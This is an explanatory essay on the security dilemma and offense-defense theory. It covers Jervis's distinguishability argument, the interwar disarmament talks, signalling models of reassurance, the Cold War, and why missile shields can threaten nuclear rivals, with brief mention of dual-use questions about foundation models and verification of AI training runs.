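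When the offense has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look alike, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what they have. Jervis thought no period fully matched this description, but Europe before the First World War came close, at least as its leaders saw things. He admitted that the theory could not easily explain how the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

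In the nuclear version of this world, each side relies on vulnerable weapons aimed at the other's weapons. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left. If every missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, 20 missiles can destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80. Both sides would then have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were.

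When the defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike, the dilemma is milder. Jervis thought this combination described most of history. Attacking was usually harder than defending, but states backed up their forts with armies and mobile guns that could also support an attack. Neighbours could learn little from the kind of weapons a state bought, so they looked at how much it spent. But a frightened state and an aggressive one may both spend heavily. Conciliation would lead the frightened one to reduce its arms, while confrontation would lead it to buy more.

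When the offense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures can be told apart, states can protect themselves without threatening anyone, but they must watch each other closely. Jervis gave only a hypothetical example, in which both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines and have become very good at hunting submarines. A state could show that it had no wish to attack by leaving the other side's submarines alone. He doubted that this would last, since a state sure of its own peaceful aims would see no harm in building the means to hunt them.

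The safest world is one where defense is strong and defensive postures look different from offensive ones. What states build then shows which of them are aggressors, and peaceful states have no reason to build the same things. Jervis thought Europe could have been in this position in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their own technology. Germany and France could each have made its frontiers nearly impregnable.

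This is not quite consistent with his claim elsewhere in the same article that nobody could have separated offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914. Both statements can be true if the technology allowed a clearly defensive posture, built from trenches and fixed guns, but no great power adopted one. In that case, whether offensive and defensive forces can be told apart depends on what states choose to build as well as on the technology. One state can't make the difference clear alone, because the intentions of a neighbour that keeps a large mobile army remain hard to judge.

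Jervis thought the safest nuclear world would be one in which states relied on missile submarines that nobody could find. Land-based missiles are ambiguous, because a state can fire them at cities in retaliation or at the other side's missiles in a first strike. He argued that submarine missiles were plainly retaliatory, because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. A state that wanted to escape retaliation would need anti-submarine forces, so a peaceful state could show restraint by not developing them.

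Jervis saw two difficulties with treating antisubmarine warfare as offensive. A state may study how to hunt submarines to learn how safe its own are, and it may need to hunt enemy submarines that attack merchant shipping. Technology has since weakened his argument that submarine-launched missiles are defensive. The American Trident II, which entered service in 1990, is accurate enough to attack hardened silos. Better guidance can therefore make offensive and defensive weapons harder to tell apart, even if no government changes its plans.

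Defensive and offensive arms can also become harder to tell apart when people change their minds about how they might fight. In the 1970s James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary, wanted the United States to be able to make limited nuclear strikes. Jervis warned that if both sides believed in limited nuclear war, the forces needed for protection would again resemble those useful for aggression.

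### Objections and replies

The best-known objection comes from Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament negotiations between the wars. He said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister agreed and added that the only way to tell whether arms are for defense is to ask about the intentions of the country that has them. If the minister was right, distinguishability would not help, because its value lies in letting others judge a state without first knowing its intentions.

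Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that the lack of a fine line was "no reason for saying that there were not stretches of territory" that practical people knew to be on one side or the other. Jervis took a similar view, though he conceded that no simple definition works, that many cases cannot be judged, and that naval and tactical air forces are especially hard to classify. Still, most people could place a fixed fort and a mobile heavy gun on opposite sides of the line. Observers can also ask which of a weapon's uses predominates without claiming that it has only one.

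The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, tried to limit or ban "offensive" weapons and failed, after the delegates had spent much of their time trying to define them. In 1932 the Germans claimed that French forts were offensive. The French argued that their army of short-service citizens was suited only to defense, and the Germans disagreed. Most nations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and movable heavy artillery were especially useful to an attacker, but they agreed on little else.

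The failure is weaker evidence than it seems that offensive and defensive arms cannot be told apart. Each government had a reason to call its rivals' arms offensive and its own defensive, whatever it privately believed. The Treaty of Versailles already barred Germany from having tanks, so a general ban would have weakened France much more than Germany. Jervis suspected that even the American delegates, who argued that tanks and heavy guns had made the offense dominant again, may not have believed it. The failure still matters for policy, because states that can see a difference but have an interest in denying it will find it hard to write a treaty based on it.

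Anti-aircraft missiles can help an attacker, even though they look like one of the most defensive weapons. Jervis wrote that Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel would have been impossible without the air defenses that covered the battlefield. The missiles attacked nothing on the ground, but they kept away Israeli aircraft, the main thing that would have stopped the Egyptian army as it crossed the Suez Canal.

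Jervis answered that their short reach still made these missiles more useful for defense than for offense. The war partly supports him, because the Egyptian army did well near the canal and lost heavily when its tanks advanced beyond the missiles' cover. The missiles made only a limited attack possible. Israel had occupied the land east of the canal since 1967, so Egypt could also describe the war as an attempt to recover its own territory. An observer would therefore have had trouble judging whether Egypt's use of the missiles, as well as the missiles themselves, was offensive or defensive.

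Forts can free an aggressor to attack someone else. Hitler built a line of forts, just as France did, and Jervis compared this to criminals wearing bulletproof vests as police officers do. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once the countries of Central Europe realised France could not enter German territory, they would "begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies". German forts in the west could not harm France directly, but they made it harder for France to help its allies in the east.

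Jervis replied that a state relying *mostly* on forts could not menace anyone. This is true, so observers have to judge a state's whole posture. Germany's forts were alarming because it was also building an army that could use the freedom they gave. A neighbour may therefore have good reason to fear a system that could never hurt it, if the system protects a state that has other means of attack.

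The objection that does the most damage is that peaceful states sometimes need offensive arms. Jervis gave three conditions under which they would:

- The offense is so strong that defensive forces cost too much.
- The state expects to lose territory early in a war and will have to retake it.
- The state may have to carry the war into enemy territory, either because the enemy will not make peace otherwise or because the state has promised to attack if the enemy makes war on an ally.

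He had a partial answer to the problem that defenders may need offensive weapons to retake territory. A state might be able to wait until war seems likely before buying them, and might need only a few unless the invader fortifies what it has taken. He had no such answer for states with allies to protect. He wrote that states with extensive commitments often have to behave like aggressors. Many of the powers whose military postures most worry others have such commitments.

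### The naval limits of 1922

The United States faced this problem in the Pacific. It could not defend the Philippines, which it then governed, without being able to deny Japan the means of protecting its home islands. Some American officials, including military officers, thought the best solution was to abandon the Philippines.

The Washington agreements of 1922 dealt with the problem without deciding whether a battleship is offensive or defensive. They set a three-fifths ratio for Japan's navy and limited the fortification of Pacific islands, so that each side's ships could defend it near home but would struggle to attack across the ocean. The United States kept the right to fortify Hawaii on the grounds that defenses there posed no threat to Japan.

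The ratio mattered because an American fleet could expect to lose ships on the way to Japanese waters. If Japan had 60 ships for every 100 American ones, the Americans would have to lose 40 before the fleets were equal, but only 30 if Japan had 70. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 percent in heavy cruisers instead of 60. Its spokesman argued that the larger American margin would leave the United States able to attack, which the Japanese public could not accept. Jervis notes that American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

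Both navies could therefore make much the same estimate of when a fleet became threatening, though they disagreed about what to do. But the arrangement depended on both governments accepting the status quo. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

### Does the theory need the distinction?

Sean Lynn-Jones (2001), a Harvard researcher who edited the journal *International Security*, defended offense-defense theory differently in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* He agreed that weapons are often difficult to classify but argued that the theory depends on the cost of attacking compared with defending, not on classifying weapons. He imagined an annual exercise at an American army training centre in which the commanders on both sides could buy any conventional weapons at current prices. The defender would have a fixed budget,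 and the attacker's budget would rise until the attacker won reliably. The ratio of the two budgets would measure the offense-defense balance without anyone having to classify the weapons.

This defense holds for the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy. It is much weaker for Jervis's stronger claim that the dilemma nearly disappears when others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, because that claim depends on the distinction.

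Lynn-Jones himself thought that some equipment was nearly unambiguous. His example, taken from the political scientist George Quester, was bridging equipment, which is mainly useful for getting an attacking army across rivers in enemy territory. But a defender who has blown up bridges while retreating will also want it to cross back.

In the 1980s some West Europeans proposed that both Cold War alliances limit themselves to defensive weapons and doctrines. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev announced that its doctrine was now defensive, and NATO sought limits on weapons suited to attack in the negotiations on conventional forces in Europe. Lynn-Jones thought it unclear whether defensive postures had ever reassured other states, and wrote that if they cannot communicate peaceful aims, the theory becomes less relevant to policy. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reports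 that offensive realists, who think the international system pushes states towards aggression, regard signalling through posture as "a doomed hope".

### Telling military from civilian technology

A state may need to find out whether something is a weapon at all before asking whether it is offensive. The political scientist Tristan Volpe used this problem to revise the older theory in *Dual Use Distinguishability*, a study of 3D printing in nuclear programmes. Volpe argues that 3D printing makes it easier to produce weapons and harder to tell civil from military motives, but that it might eventually make nuclear programmes easier to interpret by revealing more information about them.

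Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), extended the idea to all modern armaments. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity, and broke the answer into four parts:

- whether the military and civilian versions look different
- whether states develop them in different ways
- whether states deploy them differently
- how quickly a state could convert the civilian version into a weapon

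They called their second variable integration, meaning how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. An inspector learns little about the rest of a country's army from visiting a nuclear plant, but may learn about many other weapons and valuable commercial products from visiting a drone factory. States therefore face a conflict between detecting cheating and keeping their secrets, and the two variables together determine how bad it is.

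| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range of uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections |
| **Wide range of uses** | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none | Satellites since 1970, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections. Intelligence services could still check the limits from outside, because battleships had heavy armour and large guns that merchant ships lacked, and shipyards built them differently.

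Military missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect both missile sites and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stood on well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

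Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Early ones had distinct designs and few purposes, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the two superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the inspections it would need could expose sensitive information.

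Vaynman and Volpe divided 24 technologies into 29 episodes and judged that 23 of the episodes strongly supported their theory. They did the classification themselves, and some of the successes are less impressive than others. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no treaty limits them, but their results list no proposal to limit them, although they do list such proposals for drones and cyber weapons. The cases in which a technology changed category are more convincing, because the negotiators and many of their interests stayed the same while the technology changed.

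Knowing that a technology is military does not show whether it is defensive. A long-range missile in a silo is clearly military, but other states still can't tell whether its owner means to fire first or only to retaliate. Egypt's air defenses in 1973 were also clearly military, and they protected its attack across the Suez Canal. Technology that looks civilian raises a separate doubt, since a state may arm itself under cover of a harmless programme.

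In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of OpenAI applies this framework to foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. He argues that the civilian-military question has to come before the offense-defense one, because it makes little sense to call a stock of computer chips offensive or defensive. He rates a model's data and algorithms as hard to classify, computing power as slightly easier, and military hardware as much easier. A model trained to help with medical diagnosis could help sort casualties on a battlefield, and adapting a model costs far less than training it. Such models are therefore among the hardest technologies to classify by the fourth of Vaynman and Volpe's tests, quick conversion. Hickey adds that AI could also help analysts recognise military activity, and he leaves open whether this will outweigh the difficulty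 of classifying the models themselves.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines how the United States and China might monitor a hypothetical agreement to declare any AI training run above a set size. A large data centre is easy to see, since it needs thousands of chips, electricity and cooling. But the same building may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and military programmes, so an inspector who checks one use could learn about the others. Better analysis increases this risk, because a rival could combine modest records of chip use with satellite images and hiring data to work out how fast a country is progressing. The country would then want to disclose less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.

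Daley proposes letting the inspected state check exactly what monitors have collected and kept, but he says that whether this could work against a determined government is conjecture. He also argues that engineers cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on all nuclear tests required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

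## What arms reveal about intentions

A satellite photograph can show that a state has built forts along its border, but not why. Jervis's tests of a defensive weapon help an observer judge what the state's forces can do, but to judge what the state wants, the observer has to work backwards from what its government chose to build.

Suppose a state builds only forts and fixed guns. Whatever the state intends, it cannot invade its neighbour with these, but the neighbour is safe only until the state starts building tanks. If the neighbour can also infer from this choice of weapons that the state has no plans for conquest, it has a reason to expect no tanks and can worry less about unrelated disputes. Much of the value of being able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones comes from this inference about intentions, which is much harder to make than the judgement that forts are not a threat.

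### What a posture is worth as evidence

Suppose state B thinks its rival A is equally likely to be greedy or to accept the status quo. B believes that 80 percent of status-quo states would choose a purely defensive posture, but only 20 percent of greedy ones would. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 of the 50 status-quo states and 10 of the 50 greedy ones would choose it. If B sees A adopt a defensive posture, B's estimate of the chance that A is greedy falls from 50 percent to 10 in 50, or 20 percent. If both kinds of state were equally likely to choose that posture, seeing it would leave B's estimate at 50 percent.

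How much B's belief changes also depends on what B believed before. If B was 90 percent sure that A is greedy, the same posture reduces its confidence only to about 69 percent.

So far B has known a defensive posture when it saw one. If B sometimes mistakes one posture for the other, the evidence becomes weaker:

| How often B judges A's posture correctly | Chance that A is greedy, once B has judged the posture defensive |
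|---|---|
| Always | 20% |
| 90% of the time | 26% |
| 75% of the time | 35% |
| Half the time | 50% |

Better distinguishability moves B up this table, but the evidence can still fail if greedy states choose defensive postures as often as other states do. The example's 20 percent rate for greedy states is invented, and real governments have to guess the true one. Much of the argument over reassurance is about whether that rate is low or close to the rate for status-quo states.

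### How rational states come to distrust each other

Glaser argues that even rational states come to distrust each other, because when a state arms out of fear, its rival may think it was already safe. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) gives the example of the American "pivot to Asia," in which the Obama administration gave the region greater priority as China's conventional forces grew. A state may see such a step as protecting itself, but its rival may think it goes beyond what protection requires and conclude that the state is greedy.

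The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but deterrence can frighten an insecure one into arming further.

Glaser (1992) argued in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that greed and insecurity are separate traits, so a state can have both, either or neither. A state with both is difficult to handle, because its rival has to deter it without frightening it. Such a state may have caused its own insecurity without realising it, by expanding and driving its neighbours into an alliance.

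Glaser also distinguished offensive forces that a state needs for its own protection from those it could do without. Tanks reveal less about the intentions of a state that must be able to rescue an ally across open country than about those of a state protected by mountains. But even in the second case they are not proof of greed, since the government may have bought them to trade away in arms negotiations, or because one faction won a domestic dispute. A rival would have to know a lot about the country's politics to see this, so Glaser thought even a careful rival would be more likely to suspect bad intentions.

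### Kydd's way out

If arming can make a rival more suspicious, restraint ought to make it less so. Kydd's model of 2005, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain and test, shows when this works. Two states meet twice, and each time both choose at once whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows its own motives but not the other's. The second meeting decides the more important issue in most versions, and the stakes of the first can vary. The payoffs in the second meeting are these:

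| Outcome for the state | Status-quo state | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, its rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, its rival defects | −1 | −1 |

Being cheated hurts greedy and status-quo states equally, but only greedy states prefer cheating to cooperating. A greedy state that cooperates therefore gives up something a status-quo state does not want.

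Suppose each state thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other accepts the status quo, and the first meeting is worth three-quarters as much as the second. A greedy state that cheats in the first meeting can expect to gain 0.375 from it and nothing from the second, because it has revealed its intentions. If it pretends to be peaceful, it can expect to lose 0.375 in the first meeting and gain 0.5 by cheating in the second, for a total of 0.125, so it does better to cheat straight away.

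A status-quo state that cooperates can expect to lose about 0.19 in the first meeting and gain 0.5 in the second, for a total of about 0.31. If it defects, it gets about 0.19. It does better to cooperate, so each state's first move reveals what kind of state it is.

This works only if the stakes of the first meeting are neither too low nor too high. If they are a fifth of the later stakes, a greedy state gains by pretending. If they are twice the later stakes, even a status-quo state will not take the risk. The same payoffs give these limits for other levels of trust:

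| Chance that the rival accepts the status quo | Lowest first stakes that expose a greedy state | Highest first stakes a status-quo state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Kydd concluded that status-quo states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", and every row does contain a gesture that would work. But at 10 percent trust, the gesture's stakes must fall between 0.20 and 0.25, and no government can measure the stakes of a troop withdrawal that finely. Critics call this the Goldilocks problem. Kydd's answer is to start with small matters and move to larger ones as trust grows, which also widens the range of gestures that would work.

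Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. The computer assigned each player peaceful or hostile payoffs, and players knew the probability that their partner was peaceful, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. First-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much.

The players behaved roughly in line with Kydd's logic. Peaceful players made up fewer than 60 percent of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were moderate.

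In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory experiment, students cooperated much less than the model predicted, even though the conditions were chosen to favour cooperation. When the odds of a peaceful partner were one in three, two peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Governments, unlike the students, can talk to each other and take years over a decision, but they aren't told the other side's possible payoffs, as the students were.

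### What reassurance costs

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive arms are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. He doubts that states can often do this. If defense is much stronger, almost all states buy defensive arms, including greedy ones. Suppose 95 percent of status-quo states and 85 percent of greedy ones do. Seeing a state buy defensive arms then lowers the probability that it is greedy only from 50 percent to about 47 percent, so a state that wants to show it isn't greedy has to make a much larger concession.

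Weak signals of a state's intentions do more harm when offense is strong than when defense is strong, because strong defenses protect states from rivals they have misjudged. When offense is strong, a status-quo state may need offensive forces to survive. Giving them up is the most convincing way to show that its intentions are peaceful, but also the most dangerous.

Montgomery examines the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policies. Before 1914, Britain could hardly have reassured Germany by cutting its fleet, which protected Britain's food imports. Khrushchev cut the Soviet forces by about two million men in the second half of the 1950s, but he was also relying more on nuclear missiles, so American officials could see the cuts as a way to save money.

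Gorbachev's concessions were harder to explain away. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles, compared with about 850 for the United States, and to let American inspectors watch. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire, which a state planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep. Gorbachev could probably make these concessions safely because the Soviet Union kept enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against any attack. A state that relied on its army to survive would have taken a greater risk by reassuring its rivals this way.

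### The case that greed matters more

Schweller argues that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists. His more basic objection is that if every state wanted only security, states would have nothing to fear and little reason to arm. They arm because some states really are predators. The wars that Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany started were not caused by neighbours misreading them, and no reassurance would have satisfied either state. On this view, scholars who look for misunderstandings risk missing the motives that cause the worst wars.

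Schweller may be right that greedy states cause the worst wars, but the dilemma would still be important. If 10 of 100 rivalries involved a greedy state, and 8 of those 10 led to war along with 4 of the other 90, greedy states would account for two-thirds of the wars. But the other 90 rivalries would be between states that could live together, and a government that treated every rival as greedy would be wrong about most of them. In Kydd's model, too, status-quo states are afraid only because some rivals are greedy. A government that accepts Schweller's point may still need to know which kind of rival it is facing.

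### The case that intentions are unknowable

Offensive realists draw a different conclusion from the same fear. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that future intentions are harder to know than present ones. In his account, great powers try to become as strong as they can because a mistake could be fatal and no higher authority will protect them. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete because of it, and that this explains their behaviour better than the offense-defense balance does.

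Yoder and Haynes object that rational states have no reason to assume the worst, because they cannot ignore signals that greedy states are less likely to send. They call offensive realism "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational behaviour, though it may describe how people behave. But offensive realists don't have to assume the worst. In the Stag Hunt with a catastrophic worst outcome, a state had to be more than 90 percent sure of its rival before it could safely stay disarmed, so a state whose survival is at stake can weigh every signal correctly and still decide to arm.

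The problem of future intentions is harder to solve, because the states in Kydd's model never change their motives between meetings, while real states do. Even sound evidence about motives therefore goes out of date. Suppose B is 95 percent sure that A accepts the status quo, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that a new leader or a crisis will make A permanently greedy. After ten years B can be only about 57 percent sure.

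How much this matters depends on how quickly B could react. If B could rebuild its defenses within two years, it needs to trust A for only two years at a time, and its confidence over that period is still about 86 percent. A state that watches its neighbour for new offensive weapons therefore needs to know the neighbour's intentions only for as long as it would take to respond. Mearsheimer's argument is strongest where a rival could turn against a state faster than the state could respond.

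### The Cold War

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis explained why he had come to doubt that the security dilemma caused the Cold War. Both sides were afraid, but he attributed much of the conflict to a clash between two social systems. Each side saw the spread of the other's system as a danger in itself, so neither would have felt safe just because the other had stopped building weapons. This supports Schweller's view more than Jervis's earlier one.

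The security dilemma could still make the conflict worse. When the United States developed missiles that carried several warheads, supporters of the programme exaggerated Soviet progress on similar missiles. Glaser notes that the Soviet Union came to see the American missiles as a growing threat. This could happen even if neither government was peaceful, as long as each underestimated how threatening its own weapons looked to the other.

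The end of the Cold War is evidence against the view that states cannot read each other's intentions. In Moscow in May 1988, President Reagan said that when he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, he was talking about another time. He had changed his mind, and Gorbachev's concessions gave him good reason to. But Soviet aims had changed, so this does not show that the earlier hostility was a misunderstanding. A Western government might have been wrong to relax in the same way in the 1970s, when Moscow was still backing new allies in Africa.

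Offensive realists can also point out that three years after his speech about troop cuts, Gorbachev was out of office and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Western leaders could infer little about Russia's later rulers from what they had learned about him.

### Whether people see how their own arms look

The argument so far assumes that governments try to work out how their own forces appear to others. Jervis's example from the Vietnam War suggests that they often don't. Abbe (2026) recounts it in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College. During a truce in 1967, American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as a sign of continued aggression. The United States was sending more troops and supplies at the time, but the officials did not acknowledge that Hanoi could also see this as aggression.

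A natural remedy is to ask people to imagine the other side's point of view. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. They tested whether people in each country show the biases that the security dilemma depends on, such as failing to see how a measure meant as defensive looks to the other country, and whether taking the other side's perspective reduces those biases.

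They found the pattern in both countries, and more strongly among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. It could backfire when people felt the rival threatened their country's identity or goals. One possible reason is that an American who imagines how Beijing sees a new American missile battery may expect Beijing to respond by building more missiles, and so want more batteries.

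This is a problem for Herz's hope that adversaries could come to recognise each other's fear, but it does not refute that hope. Unlike survey respondents, statesmen who recognise a rival's fear can negotiate with the rival and act to reduce it.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested Jervis's remedy more directly. In surveys in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, they prompted people to think about four things that ought to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive arms, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. A survey prompt is much weaker than a decade of watching a rival build only forts, so the result bears more on whether leaders can talk the public out of its fears than on whether military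 posture can reassure a government.

A signal can also have less effect on the receiver than the sender expects. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which players could spend resources to show that they were determined. The more determined players tended to do so, but the receivers did not back down as the senders expected. The experiments tested signals of resolve, not of peaceful intentions. If the same gap applies to reassurance, a government that makes a painful concession will overestimate how much it reassures others.

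Something like this may have happened over Taiwan in 2022. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China stepped up its military manoeuvres and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. Abbe reports that American leaders later noted that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint. Such observers are most likely to miss reassurance, because it consists mostly of restraint.

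Governments may not judge a rival's arms much better than the public would. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary people, and found that scholars had overstated the difference between them. Meeting in groups may not help either. In an experiment published in 2025, he and three colleagues found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less in response to new information. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and American Cold War documents that feeling powerful makes people rely more on instinct and see greater threats. If that is right, a strong state may be slow to recognise that a weaker rival's arms are defensive.

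## Why a shield against nuclear retaliation can threaten

Jervis counted defenses for cities as mainly offensive between states with nuclear weapons, even though a missile shield can't occupy land or destroy a city and passes most of his tests of a defensive system. If two states are safe only because each can retaliate, a state that protects its cities from retaliation removes the other's protection. Jervis described this as a reversal of common sense, in which "offensive weapons are those that provide defense".

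The reversal also applies to weapons aimed at civilians. Between the wars most statesmen classed these as offensive, which Jervis thought was reasonable for that period. But once neither side can protect its cities, a state that attacked its rival's cities would lose its own. It can believably threaten such an attack if the rival attacks it or its closest allies. It can't believably make the same threat to force the rival out of a position the rival already holds, because it would lose far more than it gained. Missiles aimed at cities therefore help a state keep what it has but are of little use for taking more.

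Submarine-launched missiles are defensive on this reasoning. Since they are also of little use against the other side's submarines, each state can build as many as it likes without giving the other a reason to respond. City defenses leave the other side's missiles intact but make them less useful for retaliation. Jervis put civilian shelters in the same category as interceptors. He counted hardened silos and warning systems as purely defensive, since they help a state survive a first strike without making it easier to launch one. For this reason, some arms controllers in the 1970s opposed interceptors around cities but favored them around missile fields.

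### How the argument works

The claim that a shield can threaten a nuclear rival rests on four premises:

1. A state refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation.
2. A shield over its cities reduces the number of warheads that would arrive in retaliation.
3. A shield that can stop only a limited number of warheads does best against a force that a first strike has already reduced.
4. The rival can't be sure that the shield's owner will never strike first, so it has to plan for what it would have left.

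Suppose a rival has 400 warheads and the shield can stop 50. If the rival attacks without provocation, 350 warheads arrive, and the shield has hardly helped. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the rival's warheads, the shield can stop the remaining 40. Without the shield, those 40 warheads could destroy the owner's largest cities, and that prospect would deter the owner from striking first.

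The rival has several ways to restore its ability to retaliate:

| What the rival does | Warheads it can still fire | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 |
| Builds up to 1,000 warheads | 100 | 50 |
| Keeps 400, but hides them so that a quarter survive | 100 | 50 |
| Keeps 400, but adds decoys so that the shield stops only 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Fires all 400 when its radars report an attack | 400 | 350 |

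Firing on warning costs the rival the least money, but a false alarm would then start a nuclear war. Building more warheads is safer for the rival but leaves the shield's owner worse off than before the shield. Without the shield, an unprovoked attack would have landed 400 warheads on the owner, and retaliation after the owner's first strike would have landed 40. Once the rival has 1,000 warheads, an unprovoked attack would land 950 despite the shield, and retaliation would land 50.

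The buildup may be larger still if the rival doesn't know how well the shield works. If it fears that the shield could stop 100 warheads, it needs 1,500 to be sure that 50 would arrive after a first strike against it. If the shield actually stops only 20, the rival could land 1,480 warheads on the shield's owner in an unprovoked attack. So a shield that barely works can still cause a buildup. Dissent's *Missile Defense* similarly argues that missile defenses are destabilizing "whether the system works or not".

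The third premise depends on the kind of shield. If the shield stopped a fixed share of incoming warheads, say one in eight, then 35 of the 40 surviving warheads would arrive, and the first strike would look far less attractive. But a shield made of interceptors can run out of them, so it stops a larger share of a small attack than of a large one.

### Why retaliation is easier to stop

The physicist Steve Fetter argued that a real shield would do even better against retaliation than this arithmetic implies. His *Strategic Defenses* (1994) examined the modest system that the United States was considering after the Cold War to stop accidental launches, a rogue submarine commander or a small new nuclear power. He took its task to be stopping up to 100 warheads and letting through only one in a hundred. He thought this would require about 1,000 space-based interceptors, which are designed to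 destroy missiles in flight, and about 500 on the ground. In a war between the United States and Russia, he argued, the same system could stop thousands of warheads fired in retaliation.

One reason is geography, since only some of the orbiting interceptors are within reach of any one launch site at a given moment. More can take part if launches come from many places. Fetter estimated that the system could engage about six times as many land-based missiles just after launch if they came from bases across Russia rather than from a single point.

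Timing also matters because a state that strikes first can fire its missiles together, while one that has just lost most of its forces and perhaps some of its commanders can't. Its missiles would launch in groups at different times, giving more interceptors time to come within range.

Fetter's remaining reason concerns the odds of hitting each warhead. A shield meant to let almost nothing through must fire several interceptors at each target. Suppose it has 500 interceptors and each hits 70 percent of the time. Firing four at each of 125 warheads stops about 124 of them. Firing one at each of 500 warheads stops about 350. Letting 150 through would be a terrible result for a shield meant to save every city, but stopping 350 could be enough for a state that struck first and hoped to survive a weakened reply.

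The number of weapons that survive a first strike depends mostly on how many are on alert, since the attacker can destroy nearly all the rest. Most analysts thought that a nuclear attack would come only after a long crisis, when both sides had raised their alert levels. Fetter pointed out that governments don't always raise alert levels in a crisis. By his account, Khrushchev kept Soviet forces at their normal level during the Cuban missile crisis, and Stalin ignored warnings in 1941 for fear of provoking Hitler. A cautious planner might therefore assume a surprise attack.

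Even so, Fetter calculated that without shields either country could answer a surprise attack with enough force to kill 60 to 100 million people, so he considered the balance extremely stable. He also noted that if the two governments feared only accidents, they could agree to fit their missiles with devices to destroy them after a mistaken launch. This would cost much less than a shield and work better.

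### If both sides have shields

In a panel discussion published in 1986 as *Star Wars*, John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists said that if both sides had leaky defenses, whichever struck first could then limit the damage from retaliation. The playwright and critic Lionel Abel could not see why this would create an inequality, since two equal shields seemed to cancel out.

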